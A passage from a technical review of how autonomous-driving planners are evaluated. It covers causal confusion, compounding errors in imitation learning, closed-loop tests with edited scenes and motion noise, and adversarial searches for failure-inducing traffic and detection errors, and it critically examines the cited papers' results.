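The sample is also very small. At two frames per second, 81 frames are about 40 seconds of driving, or two nuScenes scenes. Guo and colleagues also cleared SparseDrive's memory before each frame to make the frames independent. This makes the audit easier to reproduce, but the planner normally uses information from earlier frames. Its L2 error in the audit was 0.89 m, compared with 0.58 m in its ordinary mode on the full validation set. Part of that difference may be due to the choice of scenes, but the audit didn't test the planner quite as it would run in a car.

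### Is L2 error blind to causal reliance?

Guo and colleagues finally masked the flagged objects and compared the results with those of the unaltered SparseDrive.

| Version | L2 error | Collision rate | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| High-influence objects masked | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 |
| CADET's flagged objects masked | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 |

They conclude that masking changes the planner's causal behaviour but not its L2 error, and that L2 therefore cannot show whether a planner relies on the right cues. The figures give this little support. The stability index rose by 0.009, about 8% of the distance to a perfect score, and some of that rise is automatic because the masked objects can no longer affect the plan. L2 error rose by 0.07 m, or 8%. It is more accurate to say that L2 error got slightly worse and the stability index hardly changed.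 The collision rates don't help settle this, since a single overlap at one half-second check would produce a rate of about 0.08%.

Masking also reduced the average influence of the relevant objects from 0.047 to 0.033, making the planner about 30% less responsive to the things it should respond to. Guo and colleagues describe the planner's reliance on these objects as largely preserved. The reduced response may explain part of the increase in L2 error, though the audit doesn't test this.

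To show that L2 error doesn't detect what a planner relies on, an experiment would have to change that reliance substantially and find that the error stays the same. Researchers could train a real planner on recordings with an artificial cue, such as a mailbox in every scene where the driver brakes, and train a second planner without it. If both had the same L2 error on scenes where the cue still matched the driver's actions, but only the first braked for a mailbox on an empty road, the L2 comparison would have failed to reveal a known fault. For now, Li and colleagues' experiment with blank camera images remains the stronger evidence.

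## Closed-loop tests with altered scenes and noisy vehicle motion

An open-loop test can't show how small errors add up, because it returns the car to the human's position after every plan. Suppose a planner steers a car moving at 10 m/s one degree too far to the right every second. Each one-second plan has an open-loop error of 17 cm. In closed loop, each plan starts from wherever the last one took the car. If the planner always treats its current heading as straight ahead, the car is one degree off in the first second, two in the next, and so on. It is 2.6 m from where it should be after five seconds and 9.6 m after ten. A planner that made the same initial error but used the lane markings would steer back, yet both planners would have an open-loop error of 17 cm.

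### How errors compound

Let ε be the probability that a planner chooses the wrong action in a situation from the expert's recordings, and *T* the number of decisions in a drive. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the planner would make *Tε* of them on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explain that the number can instead grow with *T*²ε, because one mistake can take the planner into situations the expert never recorded, where more mistakes follow (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010).

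On a drive of 100 decisions with an error probability of 0.1% per decision, a planner that recovers at once makes 0.1 mistakes on average. One that never recovers makes 4.9, because every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the expert labels the situations that the planner itself gets into. The extra cost of driving is then at most about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If some mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the growth can be quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*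 (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without additional assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows, for a specially constructed problem, that the growth can even be exponential when actions are continuous, as steering is.

Open-loop accuracy poorly predicts how well a planner drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes a hybrid planner for nuPlan that combines a rule-based planner with a learned forecast of the car's path. The forecast raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

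### Editing the scene in PlanT 2.0

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduces a planner for CARLA whose input is easy to edit. The planner receives a list of objects, each with a type, a box and a speed, instead of images. It also receives a coarse road map, the next 20 m of the route and the speed limit. A researcher can move a construction site by changing a few numbers, without altering anything else. The list comes directly from the simulator, so a failure can't be due to faulty perception.

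PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, from about 500,000 samples. It doesn't receive the car's own speed as input because, in early experiments, the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of knowing the speed.

PlanT 2.0 reached a driving score of 92.4 and a success rate of 83.8% on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 and 92.3% for PDM-Lite. The gap is much wider on CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.4 km. PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on these routes and PDM-Lite 61.6, using a version of the driving score adapted to long routes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the validation town from the training data, PlanT 2.0's score fell to 13.4. They suggest that this is partly because the town was new to the planner and partly because the remaining data was less varied.

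They then edited individual scenes and examined the planned path.

| Edit | What PlanT 2.0 planned |
|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's lane | To swerve as if the site still blocked its lane |
| Traffic cones removed, large warning sign left in place | To drive straight into the sign |
| Car moved closer to an obstacle | The usual gradual lane change, which now hits the obstacle |
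| Car rotated by about 10–15° while oncoming traffic blocks overtaking | To stop waiting and drive at normal speed |
| Car moved to within 6 m of a parked car that is about to pull out | To drive at 36 km/h instead of waiting |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h near a crossing pedestrian | To stop closer to the pedestrian |

The rotation test is a clear case of causal confusion. PDM-Lite starts to pull out only when the other lane is free, so in the recordings the lane is almost always free once the car has begun to turn. The car's heading is an effect of the expert's decision, like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, but PlanT 2.0 uses it as a cue to go. The planned speed jumped in all four test scenes.

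The parked-car scenario shows how closed-loop driving can create a situation that the recordings lack. CARLA arranges the parked cars in a distinctive way before one pulls out, and PlanT 2.0 brakes as soon as it recognises the arrangement. But the simulator times the parked car's move by the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays that move. PlanT 2.0 then gets closer to the stationary car than the expert ever did, and accelerates into its path.

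Except for these failures on complete routes, the evidence consists of planned paths in a few edited scenes. Those paths prove that the biases exist but don't show how often they cause failures.

### Flaws in the data and flaws in the model

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace most of the failures to the recordings of the expert, PDM-Lite. CARLA's construction sites all look alike, so a planner can respond to the cones without learning which objects block the road. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so PlanT 2.0 has no examples of sharper manoeuvres. PDM-Lite also passes obstacles with very little clearance, so a small error by PlanT 2.0 is enough to scrape one. The recordings contain no crashes, and PlanT 2.0 often keeps accelerating after a collision.

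Other failures come from the planner's design. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hits fences on narrow rural roads because its object list doesn't include fences. The speed limit affects where it stops because its input excludes the car's own speed, a misleading cue. In the recordings, a higher limit usually means a faster car and a longer braking distance, so PlanT 2.0 uses the limit, another misleading cue, as a substitute for speed.

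PDM-Lite uses the same controller as PlanT 2.0 to follow its path but doesn't scrape the obstacles, so the fault must be in PlanT 2.0's planned path. The other attributions are plausible but untested. Testing them would require retraining the same planner on recordings with, for example, more kinds of obstacle.

### Driving the altered routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, has seven planners drive 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the planners did not see in training. The table shows success rates for the four best learned planners and for a version of PDM-Lite with added rules for the new scenes.

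| Planner | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (object list) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| SimLingo (one camera, language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| HiP-AD (six cameras) | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| Extended PDM-Lite | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

The closed-loop drives confirm that PlanT 2.0 relies on cones. When only the warning sign remained at the construction site, its combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without leaving its lane. TransFuser++ relied on the main warning sign at the same construction site, and removing that sign lowered its combined score from 33 to 0.

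Some kinds of change give more informative results than others. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal changes the hazard's appearance, but the car must still yield. Across changes like this, which affect when the car should slow down or stop, the four planners' combined scores fell by only 7% on average. They fell by 54% in scenes that require new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. However, the familiar route in the blocked-road pair has no obstacle, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of added difficulty. Extended PDM-Lite's 2% loss shows that the altered routes are solvable, but they may still be harder than the familiar ones for a planner without special rules.

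### The same past with a different destination

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) keeps the car's history and changes its destination. Its simulator loads real scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and lets a planner drive the car that recorded each scene. The other vehicles replay their recorded motion or react to the planner's car, as in nuPlan. A controller converts each planned path into acceleration and steering, and a model of the car's motion calculates its next position.

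The benchmark, Causality9k, starts from 3,888 scenes with one second of history each. An algorithm searches the lane map for places the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes, at the same distance as the recorded destination. This gives 9,096 combinations of history and destination. A car approaching a junction may have to turn left in one combination and right in another with exactly the same history, so a planner that only extends the car's past motion can't do both.

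Zhou and colleagues tested the motion forecasting model MTR as an imitation planner. MTR outputs six possible paths, and the planner follows either the most probable one or the one that ends nearest the destination. They also combined MTR with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. Their reward encourages progress towards the destination and penalises leaving the road or getting too close to other vehicles. The last three columns show how the remaining drives ended.

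| Planner | Destinations | Reached | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| MTR, most probable path | Causality9k | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| MTR, path nearest the destination | Causality9k | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| MTR with reinforcement learning | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
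| MTR with reinforcement learning | Causality9k | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Causality9k | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

The combined planner reaches more destinations, but on Causality9k it also doubles the share of drives that end in a collision or off the road, from 24.5% to 49.1%. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that the planner significantly improves safety. Reinforcement learning mainly keeps cars from getting stuck. Among drives where the car does not get stuck, the success rate falls from 56% to 50%.

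The results also don't show that MTR copies its past, because MTR never receives the destination. A human driver who didn't know the destination would also miss most of the new ones. Choosing the path nearest the destination helps only if one of MTR's six paths leads there. The combined planner does receive the destination, so its advantage may come from both that information and reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would include an imitation planner trained with the destination as an input. If that planner still drove straight on when told to turn, the benchmark would have exposed copying.

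Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that feedback can correct errors as well as compound them. The car reached 37.9% of the original destinations when it followed a single MTR plan to the end, and 51.3% when MTR replanned along the way. With replanning but no controller, it reached only 15.4%, so a poor closed-loop score may reflect how the car follows its plans rather than the plans themselves.

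### Unfamiliar streets in DeepPlan

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) test planners in unfamiliar places and, separately, with noisy vehicle motion. For the first test, they converted drone recordings into DeepPlan, a set of 1,182 scenes for the nuPlan simulator. The scenes come from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, and have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. The drone wasn't following any particular car, so a program chose a vehicle in each scene for the planner to drive.

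None of the planners had trained on these places. PDM-Closed is rule-based, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and CaRL learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives scores out of 100 from tests with replayed traffic. The last two columns show DeepPlan's share of scenes without an at-fault collision and the distance it covered relative to the recorded driver.

| Driver | nuPlan | DeepPlan | Points lost | Collision-free | Progress |
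|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 5.7 | 100% | 99% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 89% | 50% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 50.3 | 86% | 36% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.4 | 79% | 49% |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 21.3 | 89% | 83% |

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously, while the rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, tends to fail cautiously. Diffusion Planner, which causes the most collisions, fits this pattern, but PlanTF causes only slightly more collisions than PDM-Closed and makes even less progress.

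The scores are weak evidence of bias from the training data. PDM-Closed didn't learn from recordings, yet it lost 44.8 points. PlanTF lost only 5.5 points more than that, and Diffusion Planner 7.6 more. Most of their decline may come from harder scenes, although PDM-Closed's rules may also suit nuPlan's roads better than the roads in this test. Street layout, pedestrian density and local driving habits changed together, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. CaRL's better result also has several possible explanations, including that its training reward closely matches the benchmark's score.

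The researchers also relaxed several limits for DeepPlan because the original ones would have lowered the recorded drivers' score from about 90 to 65, mostly for safe manoeuvres. For example, a car can be up to 3 m outside the drivable area without a violation, compared with 0.3 m in nuPlan. The relaxed limits are fairer to human-like driving but may miss some real errors.

### Independent and persistent motion noise

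In the second test, the car doesn't quite follow the planner's commands. At each step *k*, Canevaro and colleagues add an error *x<sub>k</sub>* to the commanded acceleration and another to the rate at which the steering angle changes. The planner's inputs are correct, whereas Tang and colleagues' Bench2Drive test falsified the speed reading.

With independent Gaussian noise, every error is a new draw from a normal distribution:

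$$x_k = \sigma\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here σ sets the size of the noise. The direction of each error is independent of the one before it. This kind of noise imitates mechanical jitter.

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise keeps part of the previous error:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta\,x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon_k$$

Δ*t* is the length of a step. The middle term pulls the error back towards zero at a rate θ, and the last term adds new random noise. Canevaro and colleagues set θ to 2 per second, so an error fades over about half a second. They give a crosswind and misaligned wheels as real-world examples.

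The following simplified example adds both kinds of noise directly to the car's sideways position, and the planner makes no corrections. The independent errors are random pushes of +10, −5, +5, −5 and +5 cm. The persistent errors also start at 10 cm, and each later one is 80% of the previous error plus 60% of the new push. With θ = 2, the 80% corresponds to steps of 0.1 seconds. The 60% gives both kinds of noise the same typical size in the long run.

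| Step | Independent error | Position | Persistent error | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 cm | 10 cm | +10 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | −5 cm | 5 cm | +5 cm | 15 cm |
| 3 | +5 cm | 10 cm | +7 cm | 22 cm |
| 4 | −5 cm | 5 cm | +2.6 cm | 24.6 cm |
| 5 | +5 cm | 10 cm | +5.1 cm | 29.7 cm |

The independent errors partly cancel, while the persistent ones keep pushing the car in the same direction. After many steps, persistent errors typically displace the car about three times as far as independent ones. The planner has to detect the drift and steer against it to keep the car in its lane.

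Canevaro and colleagues used three noise levels. At the highest, σ is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 rad/s for the steering rate. The table gives nuPlan scores with replayed traffic, averaged over three random seeds.

| Planner | No noise | Gaussian: low, middle, high | Ornstein–Uhlenbeck: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 90.9, 87.2, 76.5 | 88.5, 80.1, 70.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 83.0, 68.8, 52.0 | 79.3, 54.5, 42.7 |
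| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 87.2, 77.5, 63.4 | 84.3, 68.0, 52.9 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.3, 92.2, 88.4 | 93.2, 92.4, 87.1 |

At the highest level of persistent noise, PlanTF loses 49% of its score, Diffusion Planner 41%, PDM-Closed 24% and CaRL 7%. Some of this loss may occur whatever the planner does, because erratic acceleration lowers the comfort score. CaRL's small loss suggests this effect is minor.

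The two kinds of noise use the same values of σ, but with θ = 2, a typical Ornstein–Uhlenbeck error is only about half as large as a Gaussian one. The persistent noise still does more damage to PlanTF at every level, which supports the idea that accumulation is the problem. The evidence is weaker for Diffusion Planner. At the highest level, its scores under the two kinds of noise differ by 10.5 points, but each has a standard deviation of about 7.5 across seeds.

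Canevaro and colleagues also added noise to the DeepPlan scenes. The planners lost a smaller share of their scores there than on nuPlan, although the paper reports that noise compounds the difficulty of unfamiliar places. At the highest level of persistent noise, PlanTF's score fell by 32% on DeepPlan and 49% on nuPlan, Diffusion Planner's by 20% and 41%, and PDM-Closed's by 15% and 24%. A planner has few points left to lose in a scene it already fails, and the wider limit at the road edge allows more drift, so the smaller losses don't mean that the planners steer better in Munich.

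### Causal confusion or lack of practice?

A planner may drift out of its lane because it copies its own past motion. If a gust pushes the car to the right, the car's history then shows a movement to the right, and the planner continues it. A planner that relies on the correct inputs can also drift, because it may not have learned to steer back if its training data rarely showed a car half a metre off centre and at an angle to the lane. The scores in *Shift & Drift* would look the same in both cases.

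De Haan and colleagues argue that failures in unfamiliar situations are often due to causal confusion. But in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat what others call causal confusion as a result of the shift to unfamiliar situations. In their example, a copycat that brakes once by mistake then keeps braking.

Spencer and colleagues point out that the previous action is part of the recorded input, so it isn't a hidden common cause. With a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, imitation would learn the right rule. They attribute the problem to too little data or too limited a network, and say feedback makes it worse. Both sides accept that the planner relies on its previous action, but they disagree about why and about the remedy. Spencer and colleagues show that recorded demonstrations and a simulator can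 be enough if the expert sometimes visits every situation the planner gets into. Otherwise, an expert may have to demonstrate the recovery.

CaRL's stability in Canevaro and colleagues' tests could come from the practice it got by exploring in the simulator or from its different training objective. They note that the imitation planners had also trained on scenes with a disturbed starting position, so these planners had some practice at recovering. But returning to the lane after a single displacement is easier than steering against a push that continues.

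An experiment could separate the explanations by changing only the car's history. A researcher could place the car one metre to the right of the lane's centre, keep its current speed and heading fixed, and give the planner two plausible sets of earlier positions, one showing the car moving right and the other showing it moving left. A sound planner would steer back to the centre in both cases. A copycat planner's path would lie further right after the rightward history than after the leftward one. A planner that lacks practice might fail in both cases, but its two plans would differ little.

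### Scripted traffic and rendered images

Closed-loop results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Vehicles that obey the Intelligent Driver Model follow the centre of their lane and react only by changing speed, so they never swerve to avoid a crash. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human driver's recorded path among such vehicles, the car collided in 17.6% of scenes, compared with 0.1% when the other vehicles also followed their recorded paths. The human had driven safely among the real vehicles, but the simulated ones were in different places. Zhou and colleagues count every overlap as a collision, whereas nuPlan's score counts only collisions the car causes.

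Planners can rank differently depending on whether the simulated traffic reacts to them. On DeepPlan, PDM-Closed beat PLUTO, an imitation planner with a rule-based final step, when traffic was replayed (48.1 to 36.7), but lost to it when the other vehicles reacted (50.0 to 63.0). Pedestrians don't react in either test, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. A pedestrian who stopped for the human driver in the recording stops in the simulation even if the planner's vehicle is already waiting.

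Recordings made from a car also have gaps. If the planner leaves the recorded path, it may enter an area that the original sensors couldn't see. The simulator shows an empty road there because the sensors didn't record the people in that area. DeepPlan's drone recordings largely avoid this problem.

CARLA's scripts can distort a planner's training. Pedestrians start to cross only when the car gets close enough, so a planner that waited for a standing pedestrian would wait forever. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore removed standing pedestrians from PlanT 2.0's input. This avoids the deadlock but also prevents the planner from learning to slow down for someone who may be about to step into the road.

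PlanT 2.0, MTR and the nuPlan planners don't use images, so rendering doesn't affect them, but their tests also can't show whether a planner would ignore its cameras. *Fail2Drive* does test this with camera-based planners, but its images are computer-generated. In one scene, a wall across the road carries a printed picture of a road, and some planners treated the picture as a continuation of the street. A planner might find a real wall easier to recognise, because a real camera would also record reflections, surface texture and changes of perspective that CARLA renders only roughly. However, TransFuser++ hit the wall despite having lidar, which measures distance and isn't affected by the picture, so its failure is harder to attribute to unrealistic images.

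## Searching for scenes that make a planner fail

Gerstenecker and colleagues edited PlanT 2.0's scenes by hand, so they could find only the failures they thought to look for. A search algorithm can find failures that nobody suspected. It runs the planner on successive versions of a scene and moves towards those in which the planner drives worse.

### The search as an optimisation

The algorithm looks for

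$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; C\big(\pi(x_\delta),\, x_\delta\big)$$

where δ is a change to the scene, *x*<sub>δ</sub> is the altered scene, π(*x*<sub>δ</sub>) is the planner's path, and *C* is a cost that rises as the driving gets worse. The researcher decides what δ may change, such as another car's path or the planner's detections. The set Δ limits the search to plausible changes. The search method can be anything from random guessing to following gradients.

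If a search only counted crashes, it would have no way to tell that it was getting close to one, so most searches minimise the distance between the ego vehicle and another road user. A search can also maximise the planner's deviation from the recorded human path, but a planner will also deviate when it correctly steers around a car that wasn't there in the recording.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s, and a van in the next lane is 20 m ahead at 10 m/s. The search sets when the van changes lanes, but the van can't accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s². It therefore needs at least 2.6 seconds to move 3.5 m sideways, and it blocks the ego vehicle's lane halfway through, after 1.3 seconds. The planner under test starts braking only when the van blocks the lane, while a reference driver starts braking one second after the van begins to move sideways. Both brake at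 6 m/s² and neither swerves.

| Van starts to move after | Smallest gap, tested planner | Smallest gap, reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 3.8 m | 5.4 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.3 m | 2.9 m |
| 2.5 s | Crash | 0.4 m |
| 3.0 s | Crash | Crash |

A search that only minimised the gap could choose 3.0 seconds, where the reference driver crashes too, and miss the avoidable crash at 2.5 seconds. Without the limit on sideways acceleration, it could also make the van jump into the lane right in front of the car.

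### AdvSim, KING and STRIVE

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) altered the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic and recalculated the lidar data to match. It limited each vehicle's acceleration and change of curvature, and kept its new path clear of the recorded human path, so a collision-free path always exists. Across four planners, the average open-loop collision rate over five seconds rose from 14% to 33%.

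The choice of cost function greatly affected how many collisions the search produced. P3, one of the four planners, collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. It collided in 14.8% of scenes when the search maximised only deviation from the human path, and in 30.6% when the search maximised only collisions. The scenes were also partly specific to the planner attacked. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes found by attacking it, but in only 7% to 14% of those found by attacking the other planners.

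AdvSim treats the planner as a black box and uses only its scores. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) instead uses gradients, which measure how a small change in another car's steering or acceleration would alter its distance from the ego vehicle. KING calculates these gradients through a simple model of vehicle motion and saves computation by ignoring how the planner would react. In closed-loop tests on 240 CARLA scenes, it found a collision in 82.5% of them, compared with 66.7% for random search with the same computing time.

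Random search had three minutes per scene, enough for about 130 attempts at roughly 1.4 seconds each, and a single collision among them counted as success. Its 66.7% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often a single random change would make the planner crash.

A rule-based expert failed to solve about 20% of KING's scenes. If that is a share of all scenes, including those where KING found no collision, the expert failed on roughly a quarter of the scenes with collisions.

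STRIVE, also from 2022, searches within a learned model of traffic, which helps keep the motion realistic. According to Hanselmann and colleagues, it attacked only a simple rule-based planner, whose crashes can't be due to causal confusion.

### Searching a detector's likely errors

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) search for detection errors that make a planner crash, without changing the traffic. They first train a perception error model, a network that imitates the mistakes of a particular detector. It receives the true objects, a map and a vector of 32 random numbers for each object, and outputs bounding boxes that the detector might have produced. Different random numbers give different errors, including missed objects, duplicates and false detections. Because the network processes all objects together, it can also imitate errors that affect a group, such as a row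 of parked cars all detected as facing the wrong way.

The researchers modelled the errors of three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. The mismatch in precision between each error model and its detector was 15% to 32% smaller than with the best simpler model.

The tests used one planner design, a small network trained by imitation, with a separate version for each detector. The planner receives the detected boxes, a map, the car's speed and a navigation command, and plans three seconds ahead. The tests were open-loop, on nuScenes scenes that none of the networks had trained on.

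For each scene, the search adjusts the random numbers to bring the planned path as close as possible to another object. Each number must stay within κ standard deviations of its average, and a penalty discourages unlikely combinations. The search takes up to 100 steps and makes up to five attempts, each aimed at a different object. The table gives the collision rates.

| Detections given to the planner | DETR3D | BEVFormer | StreamPETR |
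|---|---|---|---|
| From the real detector | 3.40% | 3.20% | 3.40% |
| Error model's most likely output | 3.56% | 3.36% | 3.58% |
| Search, κ = 1 | 4.27% | 4.47% | 4.77% |
| Search, κ = 2 | 5.09% | 5.27% | 5.35% |
| Search, κ = 3 | 5.88% | 6.20% | 6.28% |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 85%, is BEVFormer's rise from 3.36% to 6.20%, or 2.8 percentage points.

Hanselmann and colleagues report that even at κ = 3, the errors in successful attacks were no larger than DETR3D's real ones. This makes each error believable, but not necessarily the combination that the search selected. The results at κ = 1 are the strongest in this respect because the search can go no further from the average than a typical random draw, which lies about √32, or 5.7, standard deviations away with 32 numbers per object. At κ = 3, it can go three times as far. At κ = 1, the collision rate rises by 0.7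 to 1.2 points.

The experiment uses the error model's single most likely output as its baseline and doesn't compare the search with random draws from the model. The real detector's errors are a partial control, since nobody selected them to cause harm, and they produce collision rates of only 3.2% to 3.4%. But the search can examine up to 500 versions of each scene. If each of 500 independent random draws had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision, about 5% of scenes would have at least one collision. A proper control would give random sampling the same limits and the same number of tries as the search.

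The attacks mostly changed the planned speed, causing sudden braking or acceleration. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner has learned a bias towards driving straight ahead. Another possible explanation is that camera-based detectors often misjudge an object's distance, and the planner naturally responds to a wrong distance by changing speed.

The collisions may result from false detections rather than planning mistakes. If the detections place a stopped car 10 m too far away, even a perfect planner will stop too late. Running a rule-based planner on the same detections would show how many of the collisions were avoidable with that information.

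### Edited video and its control group

Video generators can change what a camera-based planner sees, but generated video may itself disrupt the planner. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a control group to measure this effect. Its generator, CompoSIA, separately controls where other objects are, what they look like and how the ego vehicle moves. The researchers edited nuScenes video and gave it to Epona, an end-to-end planner, in an open-loop test. They chose the edits by fixed rules rather than by searching for Epona's worst failures.

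| Video given to Epona | L2 error | Collision rate | Rise over unedited generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.42 m | 0.35% | |
| Generated without edits | 1.65 m | 0.59% | |
| Vehicle cuts in or appears ahead | | 2.89% | 390% |
| Lead vehicle looks different | 2.19 m | 0.75% | 27% |
| Ego vehicle's past motion altered | 2.32 m | 1.19% | 102% |

Regenerating the video without edits raises the collision rate by 0.24 points. Changing the lead vehicle's appearance adds another 0.16 points. Without the unedited regeneration as a control, this edit would have seemed to double the collision rate, although most of the increase comes from regenerating the video.

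The cut-ins and added vehicles reduce planning performance the most, but they are real hazards, and Zhan and colleagues don't report whether a good driver could have avoided the collisions.

The appearance edit is closer to a test of causal confusion, because the lead vehicle's position and motion stay the same and the right plan should hardly change. However, replacing a vehicle may leave more visual flaws than regenerating an unedited scene. The edit also applies only to clips with a vehicle ahead, about 36% of the candidates, and these may be riskier than the rest. It is unclear whether the control result covers the same clips. A better-matched control would use those clips and replace each vehicle with its own image through the same process.

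The motion edit is relevant to the copycat problem. Zhan and colleagues kept the start and end positions of the car's recorded motion, constrained speed and acceleration at those points, and added a smooth disturbance in between. The car ends up in the same place, so they could still use the recorded future path as the correct answer. Relative to its level on unedited generated video, Epona's L2 error rose by 0.67 m under the motion edit and 0.54 m under the appearance edit. The appearance edit doesn't change the car's motion, so visual flaws could explain much of the increase under the motion edit. The collision rate is more suggestive that Epona may be relying on past motion, as it rose by 0.60 points under the motion edit and only 0.16 under the appearance edit. However, the two edits apply to different selections of clips, which makes this comparison less certain.

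### Closed-loop searches with camera images

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, adapt the traffic to each planner by running every scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles replay their recorded motion while the planner drives. A motion forecasting model then proposes 32 paths for one of those vehicles, and the program picks the path with the highest score:

$$\text{Score} = p \times c^{\,w_c} \times e^{-w_j J}$$

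Here *p* is the path's probability according to the forecasting model, and *c* is higher the sooner the path would hit the ego vehicle's path from the first run. *J* measures jerky motion, and the two weights *w* set the balance between the terms. In the second run, the vehicle follows the chosen path while the planner drives the ego vehicle again.

On more than 500 segments of Waymo recordings, UniAD's completion rate fell from 86.7% to 39.8% and VAD's from 80.6% to 40.8%. These results don't rank the two planners, because each planner faced a vehicle chosen to disrupt that planner's own earlier drive. Geng and colleagues also don't report checking whether the second run was solvable. Drawing one of the 32 paths at random, weighted by probability, would be a useful control because it would separate the effect of choosing the worst path from the effect of replacing the recorded one.

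Both runs used generated images, so poor image quality alone can't explain the drop, though it may have contributed. UniAD's detection precision is about half as high on generated images as on real ones (18.5 against 37.9). Missing a vehicle may do little harm in calm traffic but cause a crash when that vehicle cuts in.

Generating images at every step makes a search slow. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, needed 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to render one scene, and one attack takes about 60 attempts. They therefore searched without images. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and trained a small network to convert the true positions of objects into the input that part takes. The search then varied another car's acceleration and steering. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly,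 it sorted attacks by timing and angle of approach and kept the closest encounter of each kind.

The researchers then searched for a path the ego vehicle could take to escape each attack. Assuming a reaction time of one second, the path had to clear the attacking car by 4 m without leaving the road or hitting anyone else. They rejected the 15% of attacks for which they found no such path and rendered 50 of the remaining scenes for each planner. The original SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 of its scenes and the original DiffusionDrive in 26, so the copy is a useful but imperfect stand-in. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and braking by the car in front.

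Seyam and colleagues also examined why planners crash in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark in which another vehicle stands in the way, approaches head-on or comes from the side. Because DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, they conclude that planning is at fault. Their table supports this, since DiffusionDrive crashed in 30% of episodes where it detected the vehicle and 17% of those where it didn't. However, most of the missed vehicles were stationary and easier to avoid. A vehicle also counted as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, so the planner may have noticed some vehicles late or misjudged their speed.

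A planner that detects a car and still drives into it could be driving by inertia. Seyam and colleagues attribute such collisions to a shortage of dangerous encounters in the training data. The collision counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but giving the planner a false speed reading in the same episodes could help.

Collision rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Before any retraining, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP is 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues' tests and 52.7% in *CriticalScenes* (2026), so the two test set-ups probably differ.

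### When a crash is evidence of causal confusion

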